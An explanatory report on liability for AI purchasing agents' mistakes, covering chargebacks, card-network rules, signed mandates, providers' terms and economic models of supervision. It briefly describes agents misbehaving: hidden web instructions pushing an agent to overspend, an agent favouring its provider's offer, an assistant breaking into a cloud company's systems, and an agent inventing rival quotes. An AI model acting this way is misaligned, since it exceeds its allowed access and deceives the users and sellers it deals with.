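European consumers have a better remedy outside payment law. They can cancel most online purchases from businesses within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. To return the filter, the user would usually pay only the postage. The right excludes flights, hotel rooms for fixed dates and goods made to order, among other things. US federal law gives online shoppers no general right of this kind.

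In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes a credit card issuer share the seller's liability for breach of contract or misrepresentation if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. This would help a buyer if the shop sent the wrong item, but not if the agent ordered the wrong one.

### Who pays in a chargeback

Visa, Mastercard and American Express also have their own rules for reversing payments through chargebacks. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the issuer credits the cardholder and claims the money from the merchant's bank, known as the **acquirer**. The acquirer takes the money from the merchant, which can contest the chargeback with evidence. Debit card holders can use chargebacks too, so they may recover money that Regulation E would not require their bank to refund.

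The merchant bears the loss if it does not contest the chargeback or lacks the evidence to defeat it. It also pays a fee and often does not get the goods back. A successful chargeback doesn't cancel the contract, so the merchant could still sue the buyer for the price, though it would seldom do so over a purchase as small as a filter.

Who pays depends partly on what the cardholder complains about. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) explains that the same agent purchase can become a fraud dispute or a dispute about the goods. If the user admits that the agent placed the order but complains about the product, the shop can win by showing that the order matched both the listing and the user's instructions, though it may never have seen those instructions.

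If the user denies authorising the payment, the merchant has less evidence than usual. Merchants normally show that the order came from the customer's own device after the customer had browsed the site. An agent's order often comes from the agent provider's servers, with little or no browsing.

For ordinary online purchases, a merchant can shift the risk of fraud to the card issuer by using 3-D Secure, which checks the cardholder's identity. The issuer can examine up to 150 pieces of data about the device and its user. FBT Gibbons explains that an agent looks suspicious because it has no typing rhythm and connects from a data centre. The issuer then asks for a code or fingerprint that the agent cannot supply, and the payment fails.

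For agents that join their programmes, the card networks replace the card number with a **token**, a substitute number that the network can restrict to a particular agent or purchase. Chargeflow expects the issuer to bear the cost of most fraud on authenticated token payments. The token does not settle disputes about an agent that had permission to pay but chose badly. Worldpay, a payment processor, also regards liability as largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond straightforward fraud.

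Disputes over agents' purchases could expose merchants to penalties from card networks even when each dispute is small. In one of Chargeflow's hypothetical examples, customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of agents' orders. If agents place a fifth of all orders, the overall rate is 1.68%. In several regions, Visa's monitoring programme can penalise merchants whose rate reaches 1.5% if they also have at least 1,500 disputes and fraud reports a month. Chargeflow sells software for fighting chargebacks, so it has a reason to worry merchants. Nobody has published the real dispute rate for agents' orders.

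Some issuers prefer to prevent risky payments. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks agents from shopping with card details its customers have given them.

An agent may also use a payment method without chargebacks, such as Coinbase's x402 system, which lets software pay websites in stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar). These payments settle instantly, and the buyer has no right to reverse them. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but FBT Gibbons says they mostly do so when courts or the authorities ask. If the agent buys the filter this way, the user has to either persuade the shop to refund the $55 or sue it. Few users would realise that they could lose chargeback protection because of how their agent chose to pay.

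### Visa's rules for agents

Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). Goodwin explains that a company offering these payments must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits based on those instructions and keep records. Mastercard's public rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons compared them with Visa's that spring, though Mastercard has its own agent payment programme.

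According to Chargeflow, the October edition of Visa's rules requires a user's instructions to have an expiry date, allows the agent to buy only within the criteria the user set, and requires order confirmations to remain available for at least 120 days. Under rule 4.1.23.10, which TinyFish quotes, the cardholder is responsible for whatever a registered provider does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction."

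Read literally, that rule makes the user responsible even if the agent ignores the $60 limit, although a provider that allowed this would have broken another Visa rule. Its effect is probably narrower, because Visa's rules bind the banks and merchants in its network and cannot remove a cardholder's rights under Regulation Z. If a thief takes over the user's account and has the agent buy a television, the purchase is still legally unauthorised. The rule is most useful to a merchant whose customer denies responsibility for a purchase because an agent made it.

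Chargeflow also points out that the new rules contain no separate dispute procedure, and that Visa has not explained how much weight issuers should give to the cardholder's responsibility. Visa executive Jack Forestell told Global News that the basic questions would still be whether the consumer intended to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He thought Visa's approach might change for cases where both are true. The wrong filter is close to such a case, because the user did intend to buy a filter and the shop processed the order correctly.

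### What a signed mandate can prove

Many of these disputes depend on what the user told the agent. A **mandate** is a record of those instructions, often digitally signed. Google announced a standard for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025, and now develops it with the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. FBT Gibbons describes two kinds of mandate in the protocol, one for what the user wants and one for a particular basket of goods. Chargeflow, writing more recently, describes a checkout mandate, which records the purchase details and the user's consent, and a payment mandate, which approves a specific amount.

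For the filter, a mandate could work like this:

1. The agent turns the user's request into a precise record, such as "one filter for fridge model A, at most $60, before Friday".
2. The user reads the record and signs it with a secret key on their phone, usually by touching the fingerprint sensor.
3. The agent finds an offer and sends the order with the signed record.
4. The shop or payment company uses a matching public key to check the signature, and compares the order with the record.

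If anyone changes $60 to $600 after the user signs, the signature no longer matches and the check fails. Hidden instructions on a web page may lead the agent to try to spend more, but they cannot change the limit the user signed.

A mandate is therefore good evidence that an agent exceeded a limit or bought the wrong model. Better still, software can use the mandate to reject the order before any money moves. But both uses require the mandate to be correct. If the agent writes "model B" by mistake and the user signs without noticing, the mandate becomes evidence that the user asked for the wrong filter.

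Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, points out that a signature cannot prove that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in their interest or was free of outside incentives. For example, an agent authorized to spend up to $500 would comply with its mandate even if it chose a $450 offer over a $425 one to benefit its provider.

A mandate also cannot list every condition. In an example from Goodwin, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's specifications but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. Most people would consider it obvious that a passenger needs enough time to catch the second flight, but a dispute team that compares the ticket with the mandate will find no error.

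The agent's reasoning might show how it chose the flight, but TinyFish notes that the dispute process has no standard way to submit it as evidence. According to Chargeflow, none of the main mandate systems specifies who pays. That includes a draft framework from EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, which would store what the consumer approved in a shared system.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI avoids some of these problems by asking users to approve the finished order. On 13 November 2026, it announced a payment service for its agents that requires a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*). The service began with ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. On 4 December, Apetrei reported that it was reaching subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan who have American Express cards (*ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, 2026).

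The user adds a card to ChatGPT Wallet once. Before each purchase, they review the items, total and chosen card, and approve the payment with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the user authorised, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The card network then supplies a token, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number. If an important detail changes before checkout, Wallet asks the user for approval again, according to Chargeflow.

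Like Muse's approval step, this guards against overspending better than against a poor choice. A user who knows the model number may spot the wrong filter, but one who relied on the agent to find the right model will probably approve the purchase. Users keep their card's protection for eligible disputes with shops, such as over a defective item, but OpenAI's terms leave refunds and chargebacks to others unless the law requires otherwise.

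Wagman doubts that agents will keep asking for approval of every purchase, because an agent that always has to ask is only "a faster checkout button". Fortune (2026) reported that Visa expects most agent purchases to need human approval at first. Once users approve instructions instead of individual orders, they will no longer be able to stop each mistake.

### American Express's promise to cover agents' errors

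In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect cardholders from charges that result from an AI agent's error. This goes further than an ordinary chargeback, because the shop does not have to have done anything wrong. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* set several conditions:

- The card must be a US credit card that American Express itself issued.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and connected to its system for agent payments.
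- The agent must have sent American Express a record of the purchase instructions that the cardholder authenticated, and the purchase must have departed from them.
- The cardholder must first have tried to return the purchase, where possible.

The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. If the user had authenticated an instruction to buy a filter for model A and the agent bought one for model B, American Express should refund the $55. It may refuse a claim if the instruction was subjective. A user who asked for the "best" filter, for example, would have no clear way to prove an error.

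American Express had not started offering this protection when it published these terms. It said it would do so "in the future" and had not yet published the full terms or a list of registered agents. In November, ChatGPT Wallet became the first service to connect to American Express's agent payment system, but that alone does not show the protection has started.

Even if it has, the protection may rarely help Wallet's current users. If the order a user approved counts as their instructions, an agent that buys exactly that order has followed them. The protection would be more useful to someone who approved "a filter for model A, up to $60" and left the agent to find one.

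Chargeflow notes that American Express has not explained whether it will pay for agents' errors itself or try to recover the money from merchants. American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it issues many of its own cards, whereas they would need the agreement of thousands of banks.

### Who pays in each case

The results below apply when the user gave the agent access to the account or card and did not see the final order. They exclude the American Express protection and any voluntary refund from the shop.

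| What went wrong | US bank transfer | US credit card | UK or EU card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used stolen credentials | Bank, apart from the user's share, usually $50 to $500 at most | Issuer or merchant, apart from up to $50 | Issuer or merchant, apart from up to £35 or €50 |
| The agent exceeded its limit | User | Probably the user, but the merchant if a dispute succeeds | Unclear, because the user may not have consented to this payment |
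| The agent bought the wrong item within its limit | User | Probably the user, but often the merchant in practice | User, who can usually return goods within 14 days |
| The merchant sent the wrong item | Merchant, if the user can make it pay | Merchant | Merchant |

Users who approved the final order, as in ChatGPT Wallet, will normally bear the loss in the second and third cases, though they may have a right to return the goods. American Express's protection, if it applies, shifts the loss away from the user when the agent broke a specific instruction.

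The table omits the provider because payment law and chargeback rules do not require it to refund an agent's bad choice. A user who bears the loss can still bring a separate claim against the provider. Goodwin expects such claims to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it, what records exist, and the user's contract with the provider.

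## How do providers' and platforms' terms divide the loss?

A user with the wrong filter, or a retailer with 3,600 unwanted units, may still have a claim against the agent's provider. But the provider's terms, which both will have accepted when they signed up, usually make the customer responsible for what the agent does and limit the provider's liability.

### Consumer terms

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which had their current wording on Dots by 13 November, make the user responsible for a Dot's actions, for supervising it and for "transactions made on your behalf". The user must also watch their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment company. This leaves the user relying on payment rules, which seldom help when an agent with permission to pay has made a bad choice.

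Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for everything Claude does for them. They acknowledge that its actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended". They also agree not to rely on it to buy or sell securities, so a user who lets Claude trade shares breaches the contract even if no loss results.

The table compares these terms with OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, and the general American terms of Google (2026).

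| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 January 2026, with the wording on Dots from November | 8 October 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
| Who is responsible | User, for the agent's actions and purchases | User, for all the agent's actions | User, for what they do with their account |
| Warranties | None | None | None, unless a particular service's terms add one |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is more |
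| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, lost profits and lost data | All losses, direct or indirect | Indirect losses, lost profits and lost savings |
| Must a consumer indemnify the provider? | No | Yes | No |

All these limits apply only as far as the law allows. Anthropic's terms exclude liability for every kind of loss, and their cap is a fallback for places where a court won't enforce the full exclusion.

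The $55 filter costs less than any of the caps, but the user would struggle to recover even that, because the provider supplies the service "as is" and so promises almost nothing about its quality. The caps matter for bigger mistakes. Suppose an agent books a non-refundable $3,000 holiday for the wrong month, and the user has paid $20 a month for a year. Even if the provider was at fault, the user could recover at most $240 under OpenAI's or Google's terms and $120 under Anthropic's.

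OpenAI also requires users to settle disputes through individual arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account or go to a small claims court. If an agent steered a million users to offers that cost each of them $25 too much, they would lose $25 million in total. But hardly anyone would start a case over $25, and the terms rule out a class action.

An **indemnity** is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and Anthropic's consumer terms require a broad one from users. In the earlier example, Alice's assistant broke into a cloud company's systems to book her a class. If she used the assistant under these terms and the cloud company sued Anthropic over the break-in, she would have to reimburse Anthropic for any damages and reasonable legal fees. The $100 cap would not help her, because it limits only what Anthropic owes. OpenAI and Google ask for indemnities only from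 businesses and other organisations.

Loyal Agents, a project that compared consumer terms in April 2026, found that xAI's terms for Grok contain the usual "as is" wording, liability cap and user responsibility. It points out that a company building an agent on another developer's model can offer its customers more protection than the developer does. The company would then bear a risk that it could not pass back to the developer.

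### Business terms

Business contracts follow the same pattern, but the cap is normally a year's fees with no minimum. The OpenAI column below describes the May 2025 version of the OpenAI Services Agreement. The January 2026 version keeps the cap of 12 months' fees, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. The other column describes Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates to June 2025.

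| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Customer, for all activity under its account and all use of outputs | Customer, for all activity under its account and for deciding whether outputs suit its purpose |
| Warranties | The service will broadly match its documentation | None about how well the service works |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
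| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and unpaid fees | Indemnities |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, including lost profits, lost revenue and the cost of substitute goods |
| Provider indemnifies customer | For intellectual property claims | For intellectual property claims |
| Customer indemnifies provider | For claims about its content, its applications or use that breaks the agreement | For claims about its inputs or prohibited uses |

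A December 2025 version of Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms makes the customer "solely responsible" for setting up and supervising its agents and for everything they do.

If OpenAI's documentation describes a spending limit and the agent exceeds it, the retailer can argue that OpenAI breached its warranty. Under Anthropic's terms, the retailer would need another basis for a claim.

Suppose the retailer proves that its provider was at fault for the order of 4,000 units, and that the retailer had paid the provider $6,000 in fees over the previous year. If the contract caps the provider's liability at those fees, the retailer recovers at most $6,000 of its $64,800 loss and bears at least $58,800. If it had started using the agent only a month before the order and paid $500, it would bear at least $64,300. This kind of cap is lowest when the retailer has just started using the agent, which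 is also when it knows least about how the agent behaves.

The exclusions can reduce the claim further. If an agent ordered too much, the retailer would argue that the unwanted stock is a direct loss, not an indirect one. Its claim would be weaker if the agent had ordered 40 units instead of 400. The retailer would then lose the profit on 360 sales or pay more for urgent replacements, and Anthropic's list includes both kinds of loss. The retailer could still argue that the list covers these losses only when they are indirect, because it follows the word "including".

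Suing in negligence instead would not avoid the cap, because Anthropic's limits expressly cover negligence. The economic loss rule might also block the claim.

Caps also apply at each step in the chain. Suppose a small software firm uses a model from Anthropic to supply purchasing agents to 1,000 retailers. Each retailer pays $6,000 a year, and the firm's liability to each is capped at 12 months' fees. A fault in the model makes every agent order ten times too much. The retailers lose $64.8 million, and the software firm owes them at most $6 million, its whole revenue for the year. If it paid Anthropic $2 million for the model that year, it can recover no more than $2 million, and only if it shows that Anthropic broke the contract. The retailers bear at least $58.8 million whatever the software firm recovers.

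Sellers that deal directly with an AI company face similar limits. OpenAI's (2026) terms for merchants who send it product listings cap its liability at $1,000 and require merchants to indemnify the company.

### When a court can set the terms aside

Consumers in the United Kingdom have the most specific protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company that sells a service must perform it with reasonable care and skill. It cannot exclude that duty or limit its liability to less than the price of the service. If a shopping agent counts as "digital content" instead of a service, the company cannot limit its liability for unsatisfactory quality at all. An agent has features of both, so either classification is arguable.

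A cap set at the fees paid comes close to the minimum for a service, but it must also pass a general fairness test. A term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties at the consumer's expense. The test comes from a 1993 EU directive, so courts across the EU apply it too. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including terms that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the seller performs badly.

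These rules seem to have affected providers' terms. ConductAtlas' *Business Use Addendum* records that OpenAI's European terms put the cap of a year's fees or $100 in a section for business users. For American consumers, the cap is in the main terms.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for using unfair terms, which matters when each customer has lost too little to sue. In its 2026 paper *Agentic AI and consumers*, the CMA also tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's dealings with customers much as they would be for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. A shop whose agent misquotes a price must therefore compensate the customer first, then try to recover the money from its provider under a contract that caps the provider's liability.

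Businesses get less help. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a court reject a limit in a supplier's standard terms if it is unreasonable, and two cases about software show how much depends on the bargain:

- In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a faulty program overstated the local population, so the council set its local tax too low and lost over £1 million. The supplier's cap was £100,000, although it had insurance for £50 million. The courts held the cap unreasonable, partly because the council had been in a weak position to bargain.
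- In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), a mail-order company claimed £5.5 million over a failed computer system. The Court of Appeal upheld a clause that limited the claim to the price paid, because two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract.

A retailer that clicked "accept" on a provider's standard terms is closer to the customer in St Albans than to the one in Watford, at least if every rival offered the same terms. But the retailer may be unable to challenge the terms under the 1977 Act if they choose foreign law, which generally displaces the Act unless the supplier chose that law mainly to avoid it. Anthropic's terms, for example, apply Irish law to British business customers and require them to arbitrate disputes in Dublin.

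Singapore kept the same Act from its time under English law. A Singapore business that accepts Anthropic's terms has the same problem, because those terms apply California law to customers outside Europe.

In the United States, a court can refuse to enforce an **unconscionable** term, meaning one that is grossly one-sided and that the weaker party had no real chance to change. Businesses seldom win on this ground, but a farming company did in *A&M Produce v FMC* (1982), when a California court refused to enforce small print that protected the maker of an unsuitable tomato-sorting machine.

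California also forbids contracts that excuse a party from its own fraud or deliberate wrongdoing. In *New England Country Foods v VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court applied this ban to clauses that cap damages as well as those that exclude them. But the court still lets businesses limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract, and most disputes over an agent's mistakes will be of that kind.

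Gross negligence is worse than an ordinary mistake but less than deliberate harm. OpenAI's business agreement and Google's consumer terms both remove the liability cap for it. If OpenAI learned that an update was multiplying orders by ten and left it running for a week, a retailer that could prove this might recover all $64,800, but the proof would be in OpenAI's internal records.

### What a business can negotiate

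A large customer can ask for different terms. Anthropic's contract, for example, allows changes that both sides sign.

A retailer's most obvious request is a higher cap on the provider's liability. In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 retailers had a 1% chance per year of a $64,800 mistake. If the provider were at fault every time, it should expect to pay each retailer an average of $60 a year under a $6,000 cap and $600 under a $60,000 cap. A retailer could therefore get the higher cap for about $540 more a year, plus a charge for the provider's costs and risk.

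That extra charge for risk could be large, because if one fault hits every customer at once, the higher cap raises the provider's bill from $6 million to $60 million. A provider might therefore agree to the higher cap for a few customers but refuse to put it in its standard terms. It could also offer the higher cap but limit its total payout for any single fault, which the retailers would then have to share.

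A **spending limit** costs the provider less and may protect the retailer more. If the contract requires the ordering software to reject any order above $25,000, the order for $192,000 should never go out. If it does, the retailer has to prove only that the software let it through, not that anyone was careless. Some platforms set limits themselves. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) bar outside apps that connect to ChatGPT from starting money transfers.

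The retailer should also have the contract define direct losses to include the cost of unwanted goods, less what they fetch on resale. That would settle whether the $64,800 falls within the exclusions. Without this definition, the retailer could negotiate a higher cap and still recover nothing because the exclusions might bar the claim.

IMDA suggested a right to cancel within a week, which belongs in a separate contract with the seller. With that right, the retailer could return 3,600 units and avoid paying $172,800 for them. But it would need the same clause from every seller its agent might use. That is practical if the retailer has ten regular suppliers, but not if its agent searches the whole market.

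### Shops that admit or refuse outside agents

A shop's terms can determine whether an agent may buy there and who is responsible for the purchase. According to Machine Herald (2026), Target, the American retail chain, accepts purchases through Google's Gemini assistant and makes the shopper responsible for them, but its normal returns policy still applies. If an agent buys the wrong filter, the returns policy matters more than the responsibility clause, because it lets the user undo the purchase without proving that anyone was at fault.

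Other marketplaces have tried to exclude outside agents. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has prohibited "buy-for-me agents" and other software that places orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission. A user who ignores the ban risks a cancelled order or a closed account, and would have a weak case for asking eBay to help if the agent bought the wrong thing.

The main legal test of such a ban is *Amazon v Perplexity*. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent that can log into a user's Amazon account and shop. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, alleging that Perplexity had ignored demands to stop and had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user should have the same access as the user.

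In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from entering users' Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet had done so with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Her order was preliminary, so it did not settle whether Perplexity had broken the law. The federal appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), where the same appeals court held that a company could not keep entering Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had agreed. Perplexity can best distinguish its case by pointing out that Comet runs on the user's own computer and does what the user has just asked.

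The case also shows how a statute can avoid the economic loss rule. Amazon does not have to prove that Perplexity owed it a duty of care, because the Act lets a company sue over unauthorised access that costs it at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of responding. A marketplace can therefore recover purely financial losses from an agent's provider, even though an ordinary seller suing in negligence over a mistaken order could not. But the Act covers unauthorised access to computers, so it would not help a seller if an agent it had allowed on its site ordered too much.

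### People outside the contract

Outsiders cannot rely on any of these terms, because normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it (the privity rule), and the exceptions are narrow. Statutes in England (1999) and Singapore (2001) let outsiders enforce a term that the parties meant to benefit people like them. American courts apply a similar rule to intended beneficiaries. The other buyer, who paid $5,000 more elsewhere, cannot use either rule, because the retailer and its provider did not make their contract for the benefit of rival customers. Google states explicitly that its consumer terms create no rights for other people.

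Providers use these rules to protect their business partners. OpenAI's consumer terms name its suppliers and distributors as intended beneficiaries of the section that limits liability. A user who sued one of those companies instead of OpenAI would probably face the same cap.

People outside the contract never agreed to its cap, disclaimer or arbitration clause, so those terms do not bind them either. If a court did allow the other buyer's claim against the provider, the provider would owe the full $5,000, however little the retailer had paid in fees. If a court allowed a claim by a seller left with the 3,600 units, the provider would likewise owe the seller's full loss.

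The provider might then recover the money from its customer. OpenAI's business agreement requires the customer to cover outsiders' claims about the customer's content, which arguably includes an order that the agent wrote, and the liability cap does not apply to indemnities. The retailer could therefore have to reimburse OpenAI for the other buyer's $5,000, on top of bearing its own loss. If the retailer had gone bankrupt, the indemnity would be worth little and OpenAI would have to bear the $5,000.

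## Does the party running the agent bear enough of the loss to supervise it?

A business whose agent makes a bad deal usually bears most of the loss, because the deal binds the business and the AI provider's terms cap what the business can recover. This gives the business an incentive to supervise its agent. The strength of this incentive depends on what supervision costs, how many mistakes it prevents, and how much of the loss falls on others.

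### The standard model

*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the simple model of accidents that economists usually use to study such questions. Someone spends *x* on precautions, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. If an accident causes a loss of *L*, the total expected cost is *x + p(x)L*. Society is best off when *x* minimizes this total.

A deployer that bears only a share *s* of the loss will instead minimise *x + p(x)sL*. If it bears the whole loss, the two formulas are the same, and self-interest leads it to the best precaution. As its share falls, the deployer gains less from precautions, although they cost as much and prevent as much as before.

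The table applies the model to the retailer's order for 4,000 units, with invented costs and risks. For now, it treats the whole $64,800 as a loss to society.

| Precaution | Monthly cost | Monthly risk of the mistake | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 2% | $1,296 | $1,296 |
| An employee reviews large orders | $400 | 0.5% | $324 | $724 |
| An employee approves every order | $3,000 | 0.4% | $259 | $3,259 |

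Reviewing large orders is best. Approving every order costs another $2,600 a month and prevents only $65 more in expected losses.

Reviewing large orders costs $400 a month and reduces the expected loss by $972 a month, so a deployer that bears the full loss pays for the review. A deployer that bears 30% of the loss would save only $292, so it skips the review. The deployer reviews large orders only if it bears more than about 41% of the loss ($400 divided by $972).

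The answer also depends on how reliable the agent is. At the 1% annual risk in the earlier insurance example, the expected loss is $54 a month, so a $400 review would cost more than it saved. A business that doesn't review a very reliable agent may be making a sensible choice.

If part of the $64,800 loss is another party's gain, review is worth less to society. For example, if each unit cost the seller $40 to supply, $8 of the retailer's $18 loss per unit is extra profit for the seller. If the people who buy the surplus value it at the $30 they pay, the social loss is $10 per unit, or $36,000 in total. Reviewing large orders is still the best option, costing society $580 a month compared with $720 for no review. If the social loss were below about $26,700, review would cost society more than it saved, but a retailer that bore the full $64,800 would still pay for it.

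The model leaves out risk aversion and legal costs, which both matter to real firms. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, assumed that people care only about average costs and that lawsuits are free. A small firm that a $64,800 loss would ruin may pay for more review than the amount recommended in the table. When legal costs discourage victims from claiming, the deployer has less reason to pay for review because it escapes some of the losses it should pay for.

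### Businesses bound by their agents' deals

If the contract binds the retailer, the retailer bears the $64,800 loss even if nobody proves it was careless. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that people who choose to use an agent and bear their own losses will adjust how far they rely on it. Because the provider's liability is capped, a $6,000 repayment would still leave the retailer with 91% of the loss, well above the 41% at which reviewing orders becomes worthwhile. If the provider repaid everything without conditions, the retailer would have no financial reason to review orders.

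However, a firm that bears the loss may still be careless. Knight Capital risked its own money on every trade and still had no software to enforce its most important limit. A firm may not know how likely a mistake is until it has made one. The manager who saves $400 a month by cancelling the reviews may also have changed jobs by the time an order goes wrong.

### Losses to strangers

The mistake costs the retailer and the other buyer $69,800 in total, and the retailer bears 93% of that. The other buyer's $5,000 loss therefore hardly weakens the retailer's incentive to supervise the agent. The review that the retailer pays for to protect itself also protects the other buyer.

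Deployers have little incentive to supervise an agent when its mistakes cost them little or nothing. For example, an agent might reserve stock with ten suppliers while it compares them, then cancel nine of the reservations free of charge. The nine suppliers may have turned other customers away, but the deployer has lost nothing and has no reason to limit the reservations. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which deployers' effort to check their agents' work falls towards zero as their share of the losses does.

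Deployers have even less reason to supervise an agent when its misconduct makes them money. For example, an agent that invents quotes from rival sellers might save its deployer $500 a month. Reading the agent's messages to catch this would take staff time and end the savings.

Letting strangers sue for negligence would give deployers a reason to take care, but it would not stop them from using agents too much. Suppose that the $64,800 loss fell entirely on strangers, that courts expected deployers to review large orders, and that the agent was worth $600 a month to its deployer. Even with review, the agent would cost society $724 a month, more than it is worth. But a deployer that reviews large orders has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the mistakes that slip through, so it would consider only its own $400 cost and keep the agent. Shavell explains that courts in negligence cases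 generally look at how carefully someone did something, not how often they did it.

### Deployers that pass the loss on or cannot pay

Some deployers use their terms to pass losses to customers. Suppose a purchasing service runs an agent for small shops, and its terms leave it with only 10% of the cost of a wrong order. If reviewing large orders would cost $400 a month and save the service only $97, the service would not pay for the review. The review would save the shops about $870 a month, but they may not see an order until the agent has placed it.

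Other deployers are **judgment-proof**, meaning they cannot pay in full what they legally owe (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). If the retailer is a company with only $20,000 in assets, it can lose no more than that. Review then reduces its own expected loss by $300 a month, which is less than the review costs. Shavell (2005) adds that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause also take up risky activities too often. A company like this might therefore use an unreliable agent that a richer competitor would reject.

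Under strict liability, where a company is liable however careful it was, it needs assets of about $26,700 before reviewing its orders pays for itself. If it is liable only for negligence, it needs just over $20,000, because it owes nothing if it reviews its orders. Neither rule gives a company with $5,000 in assets a financial reason to review them.

Claimants may also be unable to find the deployer. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that the people behind an AI agent may be dead, in another jurisdiction or difficult to locate. If claimants can trace only one deployer in four, each deployer can expect to pay for a quarter of the losses it causes, again less than the 41% needed here.

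### Consumers who cannot judge the risk

A consumer usually bears the loss from an agent's bad purchase, so in the model their share of the loss is close to 100%. But to supervise the agent well, they also have to know how likely it is to make a mistake. Shavell notes that if customers knew exactly how risky each product was, they would pay less for the risky ones, and companies would have enough reason to make them safer even without liability. Few shoppers know even roughly how often their agent overpays or picks the wrong product.

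Users may not learn much from experience. If 2% of an agent's purchases go wrong, there is a 55% chance that 30 purchases will all go right. A user who sees this may reasonably conclude that the agent is reliable and stop checking. Users also can't learn from overpayments they never notice.

### Precautions by both sides

The seller could also have prevented the order for 4,000 units by phoning any customer whose order was ten times larger than usual. Suppose these calls cost the seller $120 a month. The table shows the risk of the mistake and the total monthly cost for each combination of precautions.

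| | Seller does not call | Seller calls |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer does not review large orders | 2%, $1,296 | 1%, $768 |
| Retailer reviews large orders | 0.5%, $724 | 0.2%, about $650 |

Ideally, both the retailer and the seller take care. But if the contract always binds the retailer, the seller loses nothing from a mistaken order and has no reason to call the retailer about it.

Splitting every loss equally does not solve the problem, because each party relies on the other and only one of them takes care. If the retailer reviews its orders, the seller does not make the calls, since they would save it only $97 a month. The retailer stops reviewing if the seller calls, because review then saves it only $259.

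A better rule leaves the loss with the retailer unless the seller failed to make a call that a reasonable seller would have made. The seller then spends $120 to avoid an expected loss of $324. The retailer bears the remaining losses, so it pays $400 for review that saves it $518. Shavell shows that several rules of this kind lead both sides to take the right amount of care, as long as courts set the standard correctly.

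The American law of mistake can leave the loss with a seller that had reason to know of the error, which gives sellers some reason to check a strange order. English law gives them no reason to look closely, because it generally requires actual knowledge of the error.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Legal economists call the party that can prevent a loss for the least money the **cheapest cost avoider**, and many would make that party liable. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that this party is often the AI provider, because users may be unable to detect a defect in an agent or to fix one they detect.

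The provider can also fix a fault for every customer at once. If 1,000 retailers use the same agent and each pays $400 a month to review large orders, together they spend $400,000 a month. If the provider could reduce the risk just as much by making the software hold unusually large orders, at a cost of $200,000 a month, it would be the cheapest cost avoider.

The change would prevent $972,000 of expected losses a month. But if the provider owes each affected retailer no more than $6,000, the change saves it at most $90,000, so liability gives it too little reason to make the change.

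Retailers might solve the problem by paying for the safer software. If each retailer paid an extra $300 a month, the provider would collect $300,000, and each retailer would save $100 by giving up its own reviews. This works only if the retailers know the risk and believe the safer software will reduce it.

Providers have a reasonable objection to full liability. According to Gabison and Xian, they fear a risk they cannot quantify, because they do not know how customers will use their agents. The same software might buy $48 mugs for one customer and $500,000 machines for another. The customer knows what the agent is meant to buy, and is better placed to set its spending limit.

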